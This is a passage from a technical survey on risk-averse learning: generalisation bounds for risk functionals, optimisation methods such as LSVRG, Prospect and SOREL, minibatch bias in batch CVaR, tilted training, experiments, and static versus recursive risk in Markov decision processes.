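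The proof handles the infinitely many loss levels by sorting the n examples by increasing loss, for one model at a time. Each loss level t selects the first k examples in that order, for some k, so the largest sum of random signs over all levels is the largest partial sum, which is only about √n in size.

Adding a model makes a set harder to cover only if it ranks the examples differently from the models already there. Liu and colleagues therefore define permutation complexity as the smallest number of orderings that can sort the losses of every model in the set, averaged over random samples. If this number is P, the distribution functions have a Rademacher complexity of order √(log P/n). For a finite set of N models, P is at most N. If A and B always rank the examples alike, P = 1 and covering both is no harder than covering one.

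Classifiers with 0/1 losses can share orderings too. On three examples, three orderings are enough to sort all eight possible loss patterns, whereas Liu and colleagues count four. Sharing reduces the number only slightly when the set of classifiers is very flexible. If n examples can have every pattern of 0/1 losses, P is the largest binomial coefficient C(n, k), which is at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1). Then log P grows in proportion to n, so the bound does not shrink as n increases.

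For bounded losses, K is finite for any distortion risk with bounded weights, even if the weights jump or fall. The risk estimates therefore converge at rate n^(−1/2) when ε is of that order, which answers most of Khim and colleagues' question. For entropic risk with γ = 5 and losses between 0 and 1, K is (exp(5) − 1)/5, about 29.5. This is smaller than 148, the steepest slope of φ, because K depends on the total rise of φ over the range of deviations.

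### Which assumptions deep networks meet

Unlike the 0/1 loss, the log-loss that most networks minimise is unbounded. This affects Liu and colleagues' comparison of five ImageNet classifiers on 50,000 images, where they give the error as of order √(log 5/n). One of the five, Inception, had a mean loss of 1.829 and a variance of about 25, so some of its losses must be at least 15.6. If losses range up to D = 15.6, the DKW inequality applied to the five models gives a margin of 0.11 for the mean at 95 per cent confidence. The other four classifiers have means between 1.247 and 1.360, so the bound is too loose to rank them. Capping the loss would reduce D but also change the tail that CVaR measures.

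The bigger obstacle is the complexity of large networks, which can fit even random labels. Over all possible weight settings, their Rademacher complexity for 0/1 losses is therefore close to 1/2. A bound that includes twice this complexity is uninformative, because that term alone is close to 1, the largest possible loss. A useful bound has to be restricted to the models that training is likely to reach.

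Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence may be unable to explain why deep networks generalise, even after such a restriction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that their argument concerns models whose training loss is much higher than their true loss. A one-sided bound can ignore those models, since a learner only needs protection against a true risk above the estimate. Such a bound remains possible in principle for deep networks, but like every generalisation bound, it would depend on some assumption about which models are plausible.

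Training may also stop at a stationary point, where the slope is zero, instead of at a minimum. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, proves that the stationary points of the sample spectral risk approach those of the true risk as n grows. The result allows non-convex losses but gives no convergence rate, and it requires the loss to be continuously differentiable in the parameters. Networks with smooth activations such as GELU can meet this requirement, but ReLU networks generally do not because ReLU has a kink at zero.

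Using fresh data avoids most of these difficulties. If a developer saves 20 versions of a network during training and chooses among them on 10,000 new examples, the set of candidates has only 20 members, however many parameters each version has. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance-based margin for CVaR_0.05 rises from 0.12 for a single version to 0.17 for the best of the 20.

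## Minimising the risk during training

Most models are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples and takes a short step against the batch's average gradient. This works for the mean loss because the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. That equality fails with rank weights because an example's rank within a batch differs from its rank in the whole training set. It still holds for OCEs if the algorithm trains the anchor together with the model.

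### Subgradients of rank-weighted losses

A model with parameters θ has loss ℓᵢ(θ) on training example i. The objective is Σ wᵢ ℓ₍ᵢ₎(θ), where ℓ₍ᵢ₎(θ) is the i-th smallest loss and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and non-decreasing in i.

If every ℓᵢ is convex in θ, so is the objective. Any fixed assignment of the weights to examples gives a non-negative combination of convex functions, which is convex. Because the weights never decrease with rank, the sorted assignment gives the largest of these sums. The objective is therefore a maximum of convex functions, which is also convex.

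If larger losses get smaller weights, the objective may not be convex, even when each example's loss is. Suppose two examples have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². With all the weight on the smaller loss, the objective is 0 at θ = −1 and θ = 1 but 1 at θ = 0, so it is not convex. With all the weight on the larger loss, it is convex with a single minimum at θ = 0.

That minimum lies exactly where the two losses tie, and the objective has a kink there. At a kink there is no gradient, only a set of subgradients, which are slopes of lines that touch the function from below. Mehta and colleagues give a recipe for finding one:

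1. Compute all n losses.
2. Sort them.
3. Multiply the sorted losses by the rank weights and add up.
4. Differentiate the sum with the order held fixed, which gives Σ wᵢ ∇ℓ₍ᵢ₎(θ).

For CVaR_0.2 and model A, the result is half the gradient on the example with loss 6 plus half the gradient on the example with loss 4. When losses tie, any valid order gives a subgradient. The recipe takes four lines of code in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. Le shows that it also gives a generalised subgradient for non-convex losses if they are continuously differentiable in θ. Liu and colleagues reweight examples in a similar way for distortion risks, whose weights may fall as losses rise, and prove convergence guarantees for their method.

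Each step requires n loss evaluations, n gradient evaluations and a sort, which takes on the order of n log n operations. Drawing a single example at random reduces the gradient evaluations to one but still requires all n losses, because the weight on the example's gradient depends on the rank of its loss.

### Why small batches change the objective

An alternative that takes less computation is to rank the examples within each batch and apply the spectrum to those ranks. Suppose each batch contains two of A's ten examples and the target is CVaR_0.2. The worst fifth of a batch of two lies entirely within its larger loss, so the batch objective is that loss. Its average over the 45 possible pairs is 3.07, although A's CVaR_0.2 is 5. With batches of one, the method is ordinary training and the average is 2.00. With batches of five, the average is 4.69.

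SGD minimises the average of the batch objective. For batches of two, this average is a rank-weighted sum in which A's i-th smallest loss has weight (i − 1)/45. The largest loss gets 0.20 and the second largest 0.18, whereas CVaR_0.2 would give each 0.50. These weights are nearly those of the extremile with r = 2. The batch objective is the same for any α up to 0.5, so lowering α from 0.5 to 0.2 would not affect training. In general, α has no effect once it is below one over the batch size. For example, training with CVaR_0.01 and batches of 64 minimises the expected largest loss of 64 draws, which is a mixture of CVaRs with an average tail fraction of about 3 per cent.

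Mehta and colleagues bound the damage for convex losses whose slopes are at most G, with a regulariser (μ/2)‖θ‖² added to the objective. With batches of m examples, the expected excess risk after T steps is at most

2·C·B·(n − m)/n

plus a term that shrinks like (log T)/T. Here C is the largest value of |s(u) − 1|, and B is the largest gap between the highest and lowest training losses over the region that contains the solution. Longer training removes only the second term. The first vanishes when the spectrum is flat or the batch contains the whole training set.

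This bound is very loose for moderate tails. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, CVaR_0.5 is 0.75 and the average batch objective with m = 64 is 0.746. A discrepancy of that size at every θ would lead to an excess risk of at most 0.008, but the bound allows almost 2 when n is large. The actual bias depends mainly on how many tail examples a batch contains, which the factor (n − m)/n hardly reflects.

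The bias can also be harmless. Mehta and colleagues clustered images of handwritten 1s and 3s from the MNIST dataset after adding 1,000 images of other digits as outliers. They used batches of 256 and falling weights, which discount the worst-fitting images. Accuracy was 97.8 per cent with one set of these weights and 96.3 per cent with equal weights.

### LSVRG: freezing the weights between sorts

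LSVRG, the method that Mehta and colleagues propose, adapts an existing technique for reducing the noise in SGD. It sorts the whole training set only occasionally:

1. At a checkpoint θ̄, compute all n losses, sort them and give each example i the weight pᵢ that belongs to its rank.
2. Compute and store the full weighted gradient at the checkpoint, ḡ = Σ pᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ̄).
3. At every later step, draw one example i and move against n·pᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ) − n·pᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ̄) + ḡ, plus the gradient of the regulariser.
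4. After about n steps, make a new checkpoint.

Averaged over the random example, the second term cancels ḡ and the first gives the full gradient under the weights in use, so the batch size introduces no bias. The noise also shrinks when θ is close to θ̄, because the first two terms nearly cancel. Outdated weights still cause an error, which disappears if the order of the losses stops changing. Each step takes two gradient evaluations, and each checkpoint takes n more.

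Mehta and colleagues prove linear convergence, meaning that the distance to the minimiser halves at regular intervals. Reaching a squared distance of ε takes on the order of (n + κ) log(1/ε) gradient evaluations, where κ is about s_max·L/μ and L bounds how fast the gradients of the losses can change. For CVaR_α, s_max is 1/α, so a narrower tail requires more evaluations.

The proof covers only a smoothed objective,

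max over p of { Σ pᵢℓᵢ(θ) − (ν/2) Σ (pᵢ − 1/n)² },

where p ranges over the permitted reweightings, and it requires ν to be at least 4nG²/μ. So much smoothing nearly removes the risk aversion. Unless a limit on the weights binds, an example's weight is 1/n + (ℓᵢ − mean)/ν. An example whose loss exceeds the mean by G²/μ then has only 1.25 times the ordinary weight, whereas CVaR_0.2 allows up to 5 times. Yet G²/μ is a large difference in this setting, as much as any one loss can change between θ = 0 and the solution. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about the unsmoothed version that people would actually run.

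### Prospect and SOREL

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prospect, which stores the most recently computed loss of every example, along with a gradient and a weight. At every step, it draws an example, takes a noise-reduced move like LSVRG's, replaces that example's stored values and recalculates all the weights from the stored losses. As the parameters settle, the stored losses approach the true ones and the bias disappears.

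Prospect converges linearly for any positive ν, and only its step size needs tuning. Its explicit rate, which matches LSVRG's, again holds only under heavy smoothing, as *Drago* (2024) points out. Light smoothing, however, leaves the minimiser unchanged if all the training losses differ at the unsmoothed optimum and ν is small enough. Each gap between neighbouring losses must exceed ν times the gap between their weights, up to a constant that depends on the penalty.

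The example with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² shows why that condition can fail. Its losses tie at the optimum because rising weights always push down whichever loss is larger. Suppose all the weight is on the larger loss, and an algorithm fully minimises the weighted loss before sorting the losses again. If it starts with the weight on (θ + 1)², it moves to θ = −1, where the other loss is 4. All the weight then switches to that loss, and θ jumps to 1. θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1, so the risk stays at 4, although its minimum is 1, at θ = 0.

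Ge and Jiang (2024), in *SOREL*, stop this oscillation by penalising changes in the weights. Their method, SOREL, repeats three steps:

1. Compute all the losses and extrapolate them slightly from their previous values, as a form of momentum.
2. Choose the permitted weights that maximise the weighted loss minus a multiple of their squared distance from the previous weights.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take noise-reduced gradient steps, with a penalty for moving θ far from where it started.

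In the two-example problem, suppose the penalty on the weights is 5 times the squared change, with no momentum and no penalty on θ. From θ = −1, the weights move to 0.2 and 0.8 instead of switching completely, and θ moves to −0.6. The next values of θ are −0.36 and −0.216, and the sequence converges to 0.

SOREL's guarantee applies to the original, unsmoothed risk and does not require distinct losses. Reaching a squared distance of ε takes about 1/√ε passes through the data, ignoring logarithms, which matches a known lower bound for deterministic methods. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many passes. This is slower than linear convergence, but the linear rates are for a different objective. Ge and Jiang note that making the smoothed answer accurate by shrinking ν in proportion to ε would increase the computation to order 1/ε or even 1/ε³.

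| Method | When the weights change | Cost to reach squared distance ε | Conditions besides convex, smooth losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVRG | At each checkpoint | (n + κ) log(1/ε) gradients | Heavy smoothing |
| Prospect | At every step | The same with heavy smoothing; linear at an unspecified rate otherwise | Some smoothing, or distinct losses at the optimum |
| SOREL | Partway, once per pass | About n/√ε gradients | None on smoothing |

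All three guarantees assume a strongly convex regulariser such as (μ/2)‖θ‖², and none covers deep networks.

### Results on regression and frozen features

Experiments with these methods use the same set of small regression benchmarks, with linear models and squared loss. The datasets range in size from yacht, with 244 examples of sailing-boat resistance, to power, with 7,654 examples of power-plant output. The usual spectra are CVaR_0.5, the extremile with r = 2 and the exponential spectrum with k = 1.

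LSVRG without smoothing converged linearly for the extremile and exponential spectra in tests by Mehta and colleagues. For CVaR, it was as slow as biased SGD, and the order of the losses was still changing after 64 passes. This fits the analysis above, since an example's CVaR weight jumps whenever its loss crosses the edge of the tail.

Prospect was faster on several problems. It reached a relative error of 10⁻⁸ for CVaR on the concrete dataset, which is about material strength, in fewer than half the passes that LSVRG needed. SGD failed to converge at any learning rate.

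Ge and Jiang's comparison looks less favourable to Prospect. On the same five datasets, LSVRG and Prospect often stopped short of the optimum, while SOREL reached it in every setting. The disagreement probably comes from the objective. Mehta and colleagues ran Prospect with ν = 1 and fitted it to the smoothed risk, whereas Ge and Jiang set ν = 0 and measured the original risk. Prospect needed fewer samples than SOREL on the power data but took much longer, because recalculating n weights at every step is slow.

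Better optimisation does not always give a better model. Mehta and colleagues measured how much predictions differed between demographic groups, on a score where 0 means no difference:

- On hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, CVaR training with Prospect gave a score of 0.82 per cent. LSVRG, which failed to converge there, gave 1.38 per cent.
- On a task of predicting US incomes, SGD minimised CVaR poorly, with a relative error of about 0.1, but had a better score than Prospect.

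Two larger tests come from WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data differ from the training data. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on features from a frozen network, which keeps the problem convex. On 10,000 Amazon reviews, the error for the worst-predicted rating was 77.38 per cent with Prospect and 77.53 per cent with an older method for saddle-point problems. This difference is well within the older method's fluctuations.

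iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras. Using 20,000 of them, the LSVRG paper compared the distribution of test losses under different spectra. Median losses were similar to those of ordinary training, but ordinary training gave much higher losses in the upper half. CVaR_0.5 did best above the 95th percentile and was generally worse elsewhere. The extremile and exponential spectra generally improved on ordinary training throughout the distribution. For a developer without a specific minority share in mind, this favours a smoothly rising spectrum over CVaR, though it is one dataset.

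### Methods from 2024 to 2026

*Drago* is a minibatch method that updates the parameters and the example weights together. It is designed to converge linearly for any positive smoothing, with both spectral risks and divergence-based criteria.

*Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) avoids batches and replaces the integral over ranks with a sum over a grid. The method's error shrinks like k^(−4/7) after k steps, so halving it takes about 3.4 times as many steps. Refining the grid does not slow this rate.

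Some users want a sparse model, in which most parameters are exactly zero. The usual penalty for this is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which is not strongly convex, so SOREL's guarantee does not apply. *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a method that also uses curvature. Much of the work is in solving a subproblem that must keep the predicted scores in sorted order, which the method does by merging neighbouring values that violate the order. On synthetic and real data, it was faster than ADMM, an established technique that splits a problem into simpler parts, and reached similar accuracy. It uses the whole dataset at each step, so it suits moderate-sized convex problems better than large networks.

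### Training an OCE together with its anchor

For an OCE, the joint objective over the model and the anchor is

λ + (1/n) Σ φ(ℓᵢ(θ) − λ).

The training objective for an optimized certainty equivalent is the average of λ + φ(ℓᵢ − λ) over examples, minimised over the parameters θ and the anchor λ. A random example gives the gradient φ′(ℓᵢ − λ)∇ℓᵢ for θ and 1 − φ′(ℓᵢ − λ) for λ, and both are unbiased for any batch size. If the losses are convex in θ and φ is non-decreasing, the objective is jointly convex in θ and λ.

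The anchor λ must carry over from one batch to the next. With λ fixed at 3, model A's CVaR_0.2 objective, 3 + 5·max(L − 3, 0), averages 5 over batches of any size. Choosing the best λ separately for each batch of two gives the biased value of 3.07 again. Published experiments often use this second method, called batch CVaR, because it is simple.

Joint training also makes the special methods for rank weights unnecessary for any staircase spectrum, because ordinary SGD with one anchor per jump can minimise the risk using unbiased gradient estimates.

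Estimates of CVaR's parameter gradient are noisy because only examples with losses above the anchor contribute, and each contribution is multiplied by 1/α. With batches of 64 and α = 0.01, about 53 per cent of batches contain no example from the tail. If gradients are similar in size across examples, the mean squared gradient from a single draw is 1/α times that of ordinary training. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) notes that algorithms which enlarge the sample to control this variance need much more computation as the tail narrows.

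*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) likens the usual procedure to rejection sampling, in which the algorithm draws examples and throws most of them away. It proposes a sampler that learns during training to draw from the worst-case distribution, which for CVaR contains only the tail, so more of each batch contributes to the gradient. The sampler has to keep adapting, however, because the tail changes as the model improves.

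A well-placed anchor has about a fraction α of the losses above it. If the anchor is above every loss, the parameters receive no gradient until it comes down. If it is below every loss, this is ordinary training with the learning rate multiplied by 1/α.

For smooth φ, the best anchor λ* satisfies E[φ′(L − λ*)] = 1. This condition defines what finance researchers call a utility-based shortfall risk, the smallest advance payment that keeps the expected disutility of the remainder within a limit. Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, use this link to derive the gradient of an OCE. The gradient is E[φ′(L − λ*)∇ℓ], because the objective's derivative with respect to λ is zero at λ*. The paper gives bounds on the mean squared error of its gradient estimator and of the stochastic gradient method built on it. The results cover entropic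 risk, mean-variance and smoothed forms of CVaR.

### Entropic risk and tilted training

Differentiating the logarithmic form of entropic risk gives a ratio of two expectations, as *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) writes it:

E[exp(γL)∇ℓ] / E[exp(γL)].

A batch gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but the ratio of the two estimates is biased. The batch estimate of the risk itself is also biased. At γ = 1, model A's entropic risk is 3.92, but the average estimate over batches of two is 2.59. The large loss raises the estimate only in batches that contain it, and the logarithm dampens its effect there.

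Dropping the logarithm removes the bias, and minimising E[exp(γL)] still selects the same model. But the gradients then vary enormously in size. For A, they are about 50 times as large as with the logarithm, and this factor changes as the model improves, so no single learning rate works well throughout training.

In 2020 Tian Li and colleagues reintroduced entropic risk to supervised learning under the name tilted empirical risk minimisation. Its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(γℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and γ is the "tilt". A positive tilt gives more weight to examples with high losses, while a negative tilt gives more weight to those with low losses, as in the inverted entropic risk. A tilt of zero gives ordinary training. Lee and colleagues describe the method's aims as fairness, which calls for a positive tilt, and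 robustness to outliers, which calls for a negative one.

To train in batches, one can keep a running estimate M of E[exp(γL)], update it a little with each batch, and weight each example's gradient by exp(γℓᵢ)/M. The bias shrinks as M averages over more batches. This is a form of joint minimisation, because (1/γ) log M serves as the anchor, and the best anchor for entropic risk is the risk itself. If M lags behind, the weights can still be far too large. For example, at γ = 1, an anchor that is 3 too low makes every weight about 20 times too large.

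*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) instead changes the objective slightly, by modifying the relative-entropy penalty in the objective's worst-case form. A parameter controls the trade-off between accuracy of the approximation and ease of optimisation. In one experiment, an intermediate value of 0.001 worked best.

*LongTails* (2026), a collection of automated research results in optimisation, covers a harder problem in which the objective averages many entropic risks, one per example. Its bound on the number of samples grows like 1/ε² as the target error ε shrinks, and also grows with a constant that caps the ratio E[exp(2L)]/E[exp(L)]². This ratio measures how much rare large values dominate, and is 6.6 for A's losses. The dominance of rare large values therefore slows training, as well as making entropic risk hard to estimate for a fixed model.

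### Batch CVaR and a variance penalty on CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues compared three training objectives on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The model was ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and the loss was log-loss. They trained it for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with batches of 100 and the Adam optimiser. The objectives were the mean loss, batch CVaR with α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and sample variance penalisation, which minimises

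mean loss + c · standard deviation of the losses,

with c = 0.5 or 1. They averaged every result over ten trials and judged the models by CVaR.

After about 40 epochs, the networks trained to minimise batch CVaR had a worse CVaR on test images than those trained on the mean. The variance penalty did as well as batch CVaR or better at its best epoch, and its results varied much less from epoch to epoch. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline of batch CVaR to over-training, and report that CVaR methods did worse than ordinary training in several settings in the adaptive-sampling study.

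A plausible cause is that, at α = 0.2, each training step uses only the 20 images in the tail of a batch of 100, and these probably include the most ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Minibatch bias is an unlikely explanation, because at this batch size it would cause an error of less than half a per cent for evenly spread losses.

The variance penalty spreads its attention more evenly. Its gradient gives example i the weight

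(1/n)(1 + c(ℓᵢ − mean)/SD),

so every image contributes, and more so the higher its loss. For model A at c = 1, the losses of 6 and 4 have weights of 0.32 and 0.21, compared with 0.50 each under CVaR_0.2. The two losses of 0 have slightly negative weights, −0.01 each, because the penalty is not monotone. This cannot happen at c = 1 when losses are non-negative and their standard deviation is at least their mean, which is common for a well-trained classifier with a few large errors.

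We can also choose c in a principled way by setting c = √((1 − α)/α), which makes the objective the standard-deviation upper bound on CVaR_α. The two values that Lee and colleagues tried correspond to α = 0.8 and α = 0.5, and α = 0.2 would need c = 2. Results from one dataset and one network are not enough to show that the penalty is generally better, but they do make it a baseline that more elaborate CVaR methods should have to beat.

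### When the network fits all its training data

If losses are non-negative and some setting of the parameters gives zero loss on every training example, that setting minimises the mean, every OCE and every spectral risk. A near-perfect fit almost minimises them too. For example, if the mean training loss is 0.001, CVaR_0.2 is at most 0.005.

Ordinary training on log-loss already concentrates on badly fitted examples, even without a risk functional. The slope of the log-loss ℓ with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − exp(−ℓ), which is 0.63 for a loss of 1 and 0.001 for a loss of 0.001. Well-fitted examples therefore contribute very little to the gradient, although their loss never reaches exactly zero.

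When a network can fit the training data almost perfectly, different objectives can still lead to different networks, because training takes different routes to that fit, and the networks can make different errors on new data. But the objective no longer determines which network is preferable, and a guarantee about CVaR on the training set gives little information about the test set. The choice of functional has more influence when the model cannot fit all the training data, as happens with strong regularisation, early stopping, noisy targets, a linear layer on frozen features, or a single pass over the data.

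### Signs of failure

A falling training curve can hide most of these problems, particularly if it plots the batch objective. The following checks need only the losses on the full training set and on held-out data:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The risk on the full training set is well above the average batch objective | Minibatch bias | Larger batches or a persistent anchor |
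| The share of losses above a CVaR anchor is far from α | The anchor lags behind the model | Reset it to the sample quantile, or raise its step size |
| Examples keep entering and leaving the tail while the risk stalls | Ties near the optimum | Smoothing, or gradual weight changes as in SOREL |
| One example has most of the weight in a batch | γ is too large for the batch size | A smaller γ or larger batches |
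| The same examples stay in the tail throughout training | Wrong labels or impossible cases | Inspect them by hand |
| Held-out tail risk rises while training risk falls | Overfitting | Earlier stopping or more regularisation |
| Ordinary training has an equal or lower held-out tail risk | The functional adds noise without benefit | The mean, or a variance penalty |

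## Applying the functionals to decisions over time

So far, each loss has come from a single prediction. A robot or a trading program instead makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the choices and losses that follow. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and the loss for that step. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy can also depend on what happened earlier. Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy when the transition probabilities are unknown.

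If the aim is the lowest expected total loss, some Markov policy is optimal, and one can find it by working backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the smallest possible sum of the immediate loss and the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and it relies on the fact that an expectation can be taken in stages. Most other risk functionals can't, so there are two different ways to apply them to losses L₁, …, L_T:

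- Static risk: ρ(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)
- Recursive risk: ρ(L₁ + ρ(L₂ + ρ(L₃ + …))), where each inner ρ is conditional on what has happened so far

### Two coins

Two fair coins are tossed, and the loss is 1 if both show tails and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 with probability 1/4, which accounts for half of the worst 50% of outcomes, so the static CVaR_0.5, the average loss over that worst 50%, is 0.5.

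The recursive version first computes the risk that remains after the first toss. If the toss was heads, this risk is 0. If it was tails, the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its CVaR_0.5 is 1. Before the first toss, the agent therefore faces a risk of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The CVaR_0.5 of that is also 1, so the recursive risk equals the largest possible loss.

In its worst-case form, CVaR_0.5 can at most double the probability of an outcome. The recursive version can double it at every toss, which here raises the probability of the loss from 1/4 to 1. With ten coins and a loss of 1 only if all show tails, the static value is about 0.002 and the recursive value is still 1.

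Recursive CVaR can also be lower than static CVaR. Suppose the first step leads to a loss of 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise to a state where the loss is 1 with probability 1/6. The overall probability of a loss is 0.5, so the static CVaR_0.5 is 1. The recursive value is only 0.87, because the recursion replaces the second state with its own CVaR_0.5, which is 1/3.

Entropic risk has the same value whether it is calculated statically or recursively. At γ = 1, the static value for two coins is log(3/4 + e/4) = 0.357. In the recursive calculation, the risk after tails is log((1 + e)/2) = 0.620. The outer exponential cancels this logarithm, so the average is again 3/4 + e/4 and the risk is again 0.357.

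### Plans that the agent later rejects

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* gives a two-step example, converted here to losses, in which a static criterion can make an agent later prefer a different action from the one it planned. In the first step, the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 1 and a gamble with a loss of 1.5 with probability 1/4 and no loss otherwise.

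| Second step | Total loss (probability) | Static CVaR_0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 1 (1/2), 2 (1/2) | 2.00 |
| Always gamble | 0 (3/8), 1 (3/8), 1.5 (1/8), 2.5 (1/8) | 2.00 |
| Gamble after a loss of 1, otherwise play safe | 1 (7/8), 2.5 (1/8) | 1.75 |

The best plan is to gamble after a bad start. But an agent that has lost 1 and recalculates CVaR_0.25 for the second step gets 1.5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action, so it now prefers the safe action. Switching to it raises the plan's CVaR_0.25 from 1.75 to 2. This conflict is called time inconsistency. The best policy for a static risk may also depend on history, as it does here, where the agent faces the same state and options after either first loss.

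A family of conditional risk functionals is time consistent if replacing the uncertain future loss with its later risk never changes the risk today. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that very few functionals allow this. They consider bounded losses, with fresh continuous randomness arriving at every step, and assume that:

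- today's risk depends only on the distribution of the total loss,
- the family is time consistent,
- higher losses never lower the risk, a loss of 0 has risk 0, and adding an amount that is already known adds exactly that amount,
- a positive loss with positive probability has positive risk.

The functional must then be entropic risk with a constant γ, which equals the mean at γ = 0 and approaches the largest possible loss as γ → ∞. Entropic risk with a negative γ, which favours risk, also satisfies the conditions but is not convex. Only the mean and the largest loss are coherent.

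The proof starts with the risk of one small coin toss, which determines γ. A random walk made of such tosses, stopped at suitable times, can approximate any bounded loss distribution. By time consistency, the risk of a single toss then determines the risk of the whole walk.

Dropping the requirement about added constants allows other functionals. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions, the allowed functionals are exactly the ordinary certainty equivalents v⁻¹(E[v(L)]). They also cite Weber's result that a weaker form of consistency leads to the shortfall risk measures.

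Recursive CVaR is not law invariant, so the theorem does not apply to it. A loss of 1 with probability 1/4 has a recursive CVaR_0.5 of 1 if two coin tosses reveal it in stages, but 0.5 if the agent learns the outcome all at once. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) shows that every time-consistent measure of this kind is a chain of one-step measures.

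Discounting complicates the exception for entropic risk. If later losses are discounted by a factor β < 1 per step, the second loss enters the static entropic risk of L₁ + βL₂ as β times its entropic risk at level βγ. Risk aversion therefore decreases over time, and a recursion that keeps γ constant gives a different result.

### Choosing static or recursive risk

Static risk is easier to interpret than nested risk because a static CVaR_0.05 is the average total loss in the worst 5 per cent of runs, whereas a nested CVaR_0.05 has no such meaning. Anyone can estimate the static value by running the policy many times.

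The argument for recursive risk is partly about how the agent behaves during a run. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, point out that a static criterion may let an agent enter very risky states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control. An example is the plan to gamble after a bad start, much like a trader trying to win back losses. Recursive risk also preserves the Bellman equation and the existence of an optimal Markov policy. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, note that recursive OCEs are a special case of preferences that Sarver derived from axioms. When the OCE is coherent, the recursion is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can alter the transition probabilities at every step.

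Static risk therefore suits problems where only the total matters and the agent can commit to a plan. Recursive risk suits problems where the situation must be acceptable at every step, or where whoever is in charge later will make a new decision.

In a third method, common in practice, the agent learns the distribution of future losses in each state and picks the action with the lowest CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, note that the resulting policy is optimal for neither the static nor the recursive criterion. In the two-step example, this policy always chooses the safe action and has a static CVaR_0.25 of 2.

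### Static OCEs with the anchor in the state

*A Reductions Approach* solves the static problem for any OCE by changing the order of two minimisations:

min over policies and λ of { λ + E[φ(L − λ)] } = min over λ of { λ + min over policies of E[φ(L − λ)] }.

For a fixed anchor, the inner problem is to minimise an expected cost that depends on the total loss. An ordinary algorithm can solve it if the state includes the running total:

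1. Choose an anchor λ and give the agent a starting budget of λ.
2. After each step, subtract the loss from the budget, and treat the budget as part of the state.
3. Charge nothing until the end, then charge φ(−b), where b is the remaining budget. Find the policy with the lowest expected charge.
4. Choose the λ for which λ plus this expected charge is lowest.

A Markov policy is enough in the enlarged problem because the budget contains all the relevant information about the past. One value function that covers all budgets also covers all starting anchors, so the agent doesn't have to learn from scratch for each λ.

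In the two-step example with CVaR_0.25, take λ = 1. After a first loss of 1, the budget is 0. The safe action exceeds it by 1, while the gamble exceeds it by 0.375 on average, so the agent gambles. After a first loss of 0, the budget is 1, which the safe action never exceeds. The average excess is 0.1875, and 1 + 4 × 0.1875 = 1.75. The results for other anchors are:

| Anchor λ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2 | 2.5 |
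|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest objective | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The objective has two local minima, so it is not convex in the anchor. A local search that starts near 2 ends at a risk of 2, the same as always playing safe. *A Reductions Approach* instead searches a grid of anchors with a spacing of about one over the number of episodes. The error from using a grid is small compared with the error from learning.

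The theoretical results bound the agent's regret, which is the amount by which the risks of its policies exceed the best possible risk, summed over K episodes. If total losses lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most that of the ordinary algorithm in the enlarged problem, multiplied by the largest absolute value of φ on [−1, 1]. This factor is 1/α for CVaR_α and about 29.5 for entropic risk at γ = 5. With N state–action pairs and T steps per episode, a standard algorithm that favours little-explored actions has regret of order (1/α)√(NTK) for CVaR, ignoring logarithmic factors. A more careful analysis gives a bound that matches the known lower bound. The budget makes learning only slightly harder because the agent already knows how it changes.

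The same reduction works for some problems with very many states, including those where the agent observes mostly background it cannot influence. A second version uses policy gradients, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. It converges to the best OCE, and an upper bound on its risk worsens by at most the estimation error each round. These results assume that the total loss can take only finitely many values, and the bound grows with the number of values.

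The experiments use the two-step example. Converted to losses, the average results over ten runs are:

| Criterion | Optimistic method | Policy gradient | Best Markov policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR_0.25 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| CVaR_0.5 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Mean-variance, c = 1 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.55 |
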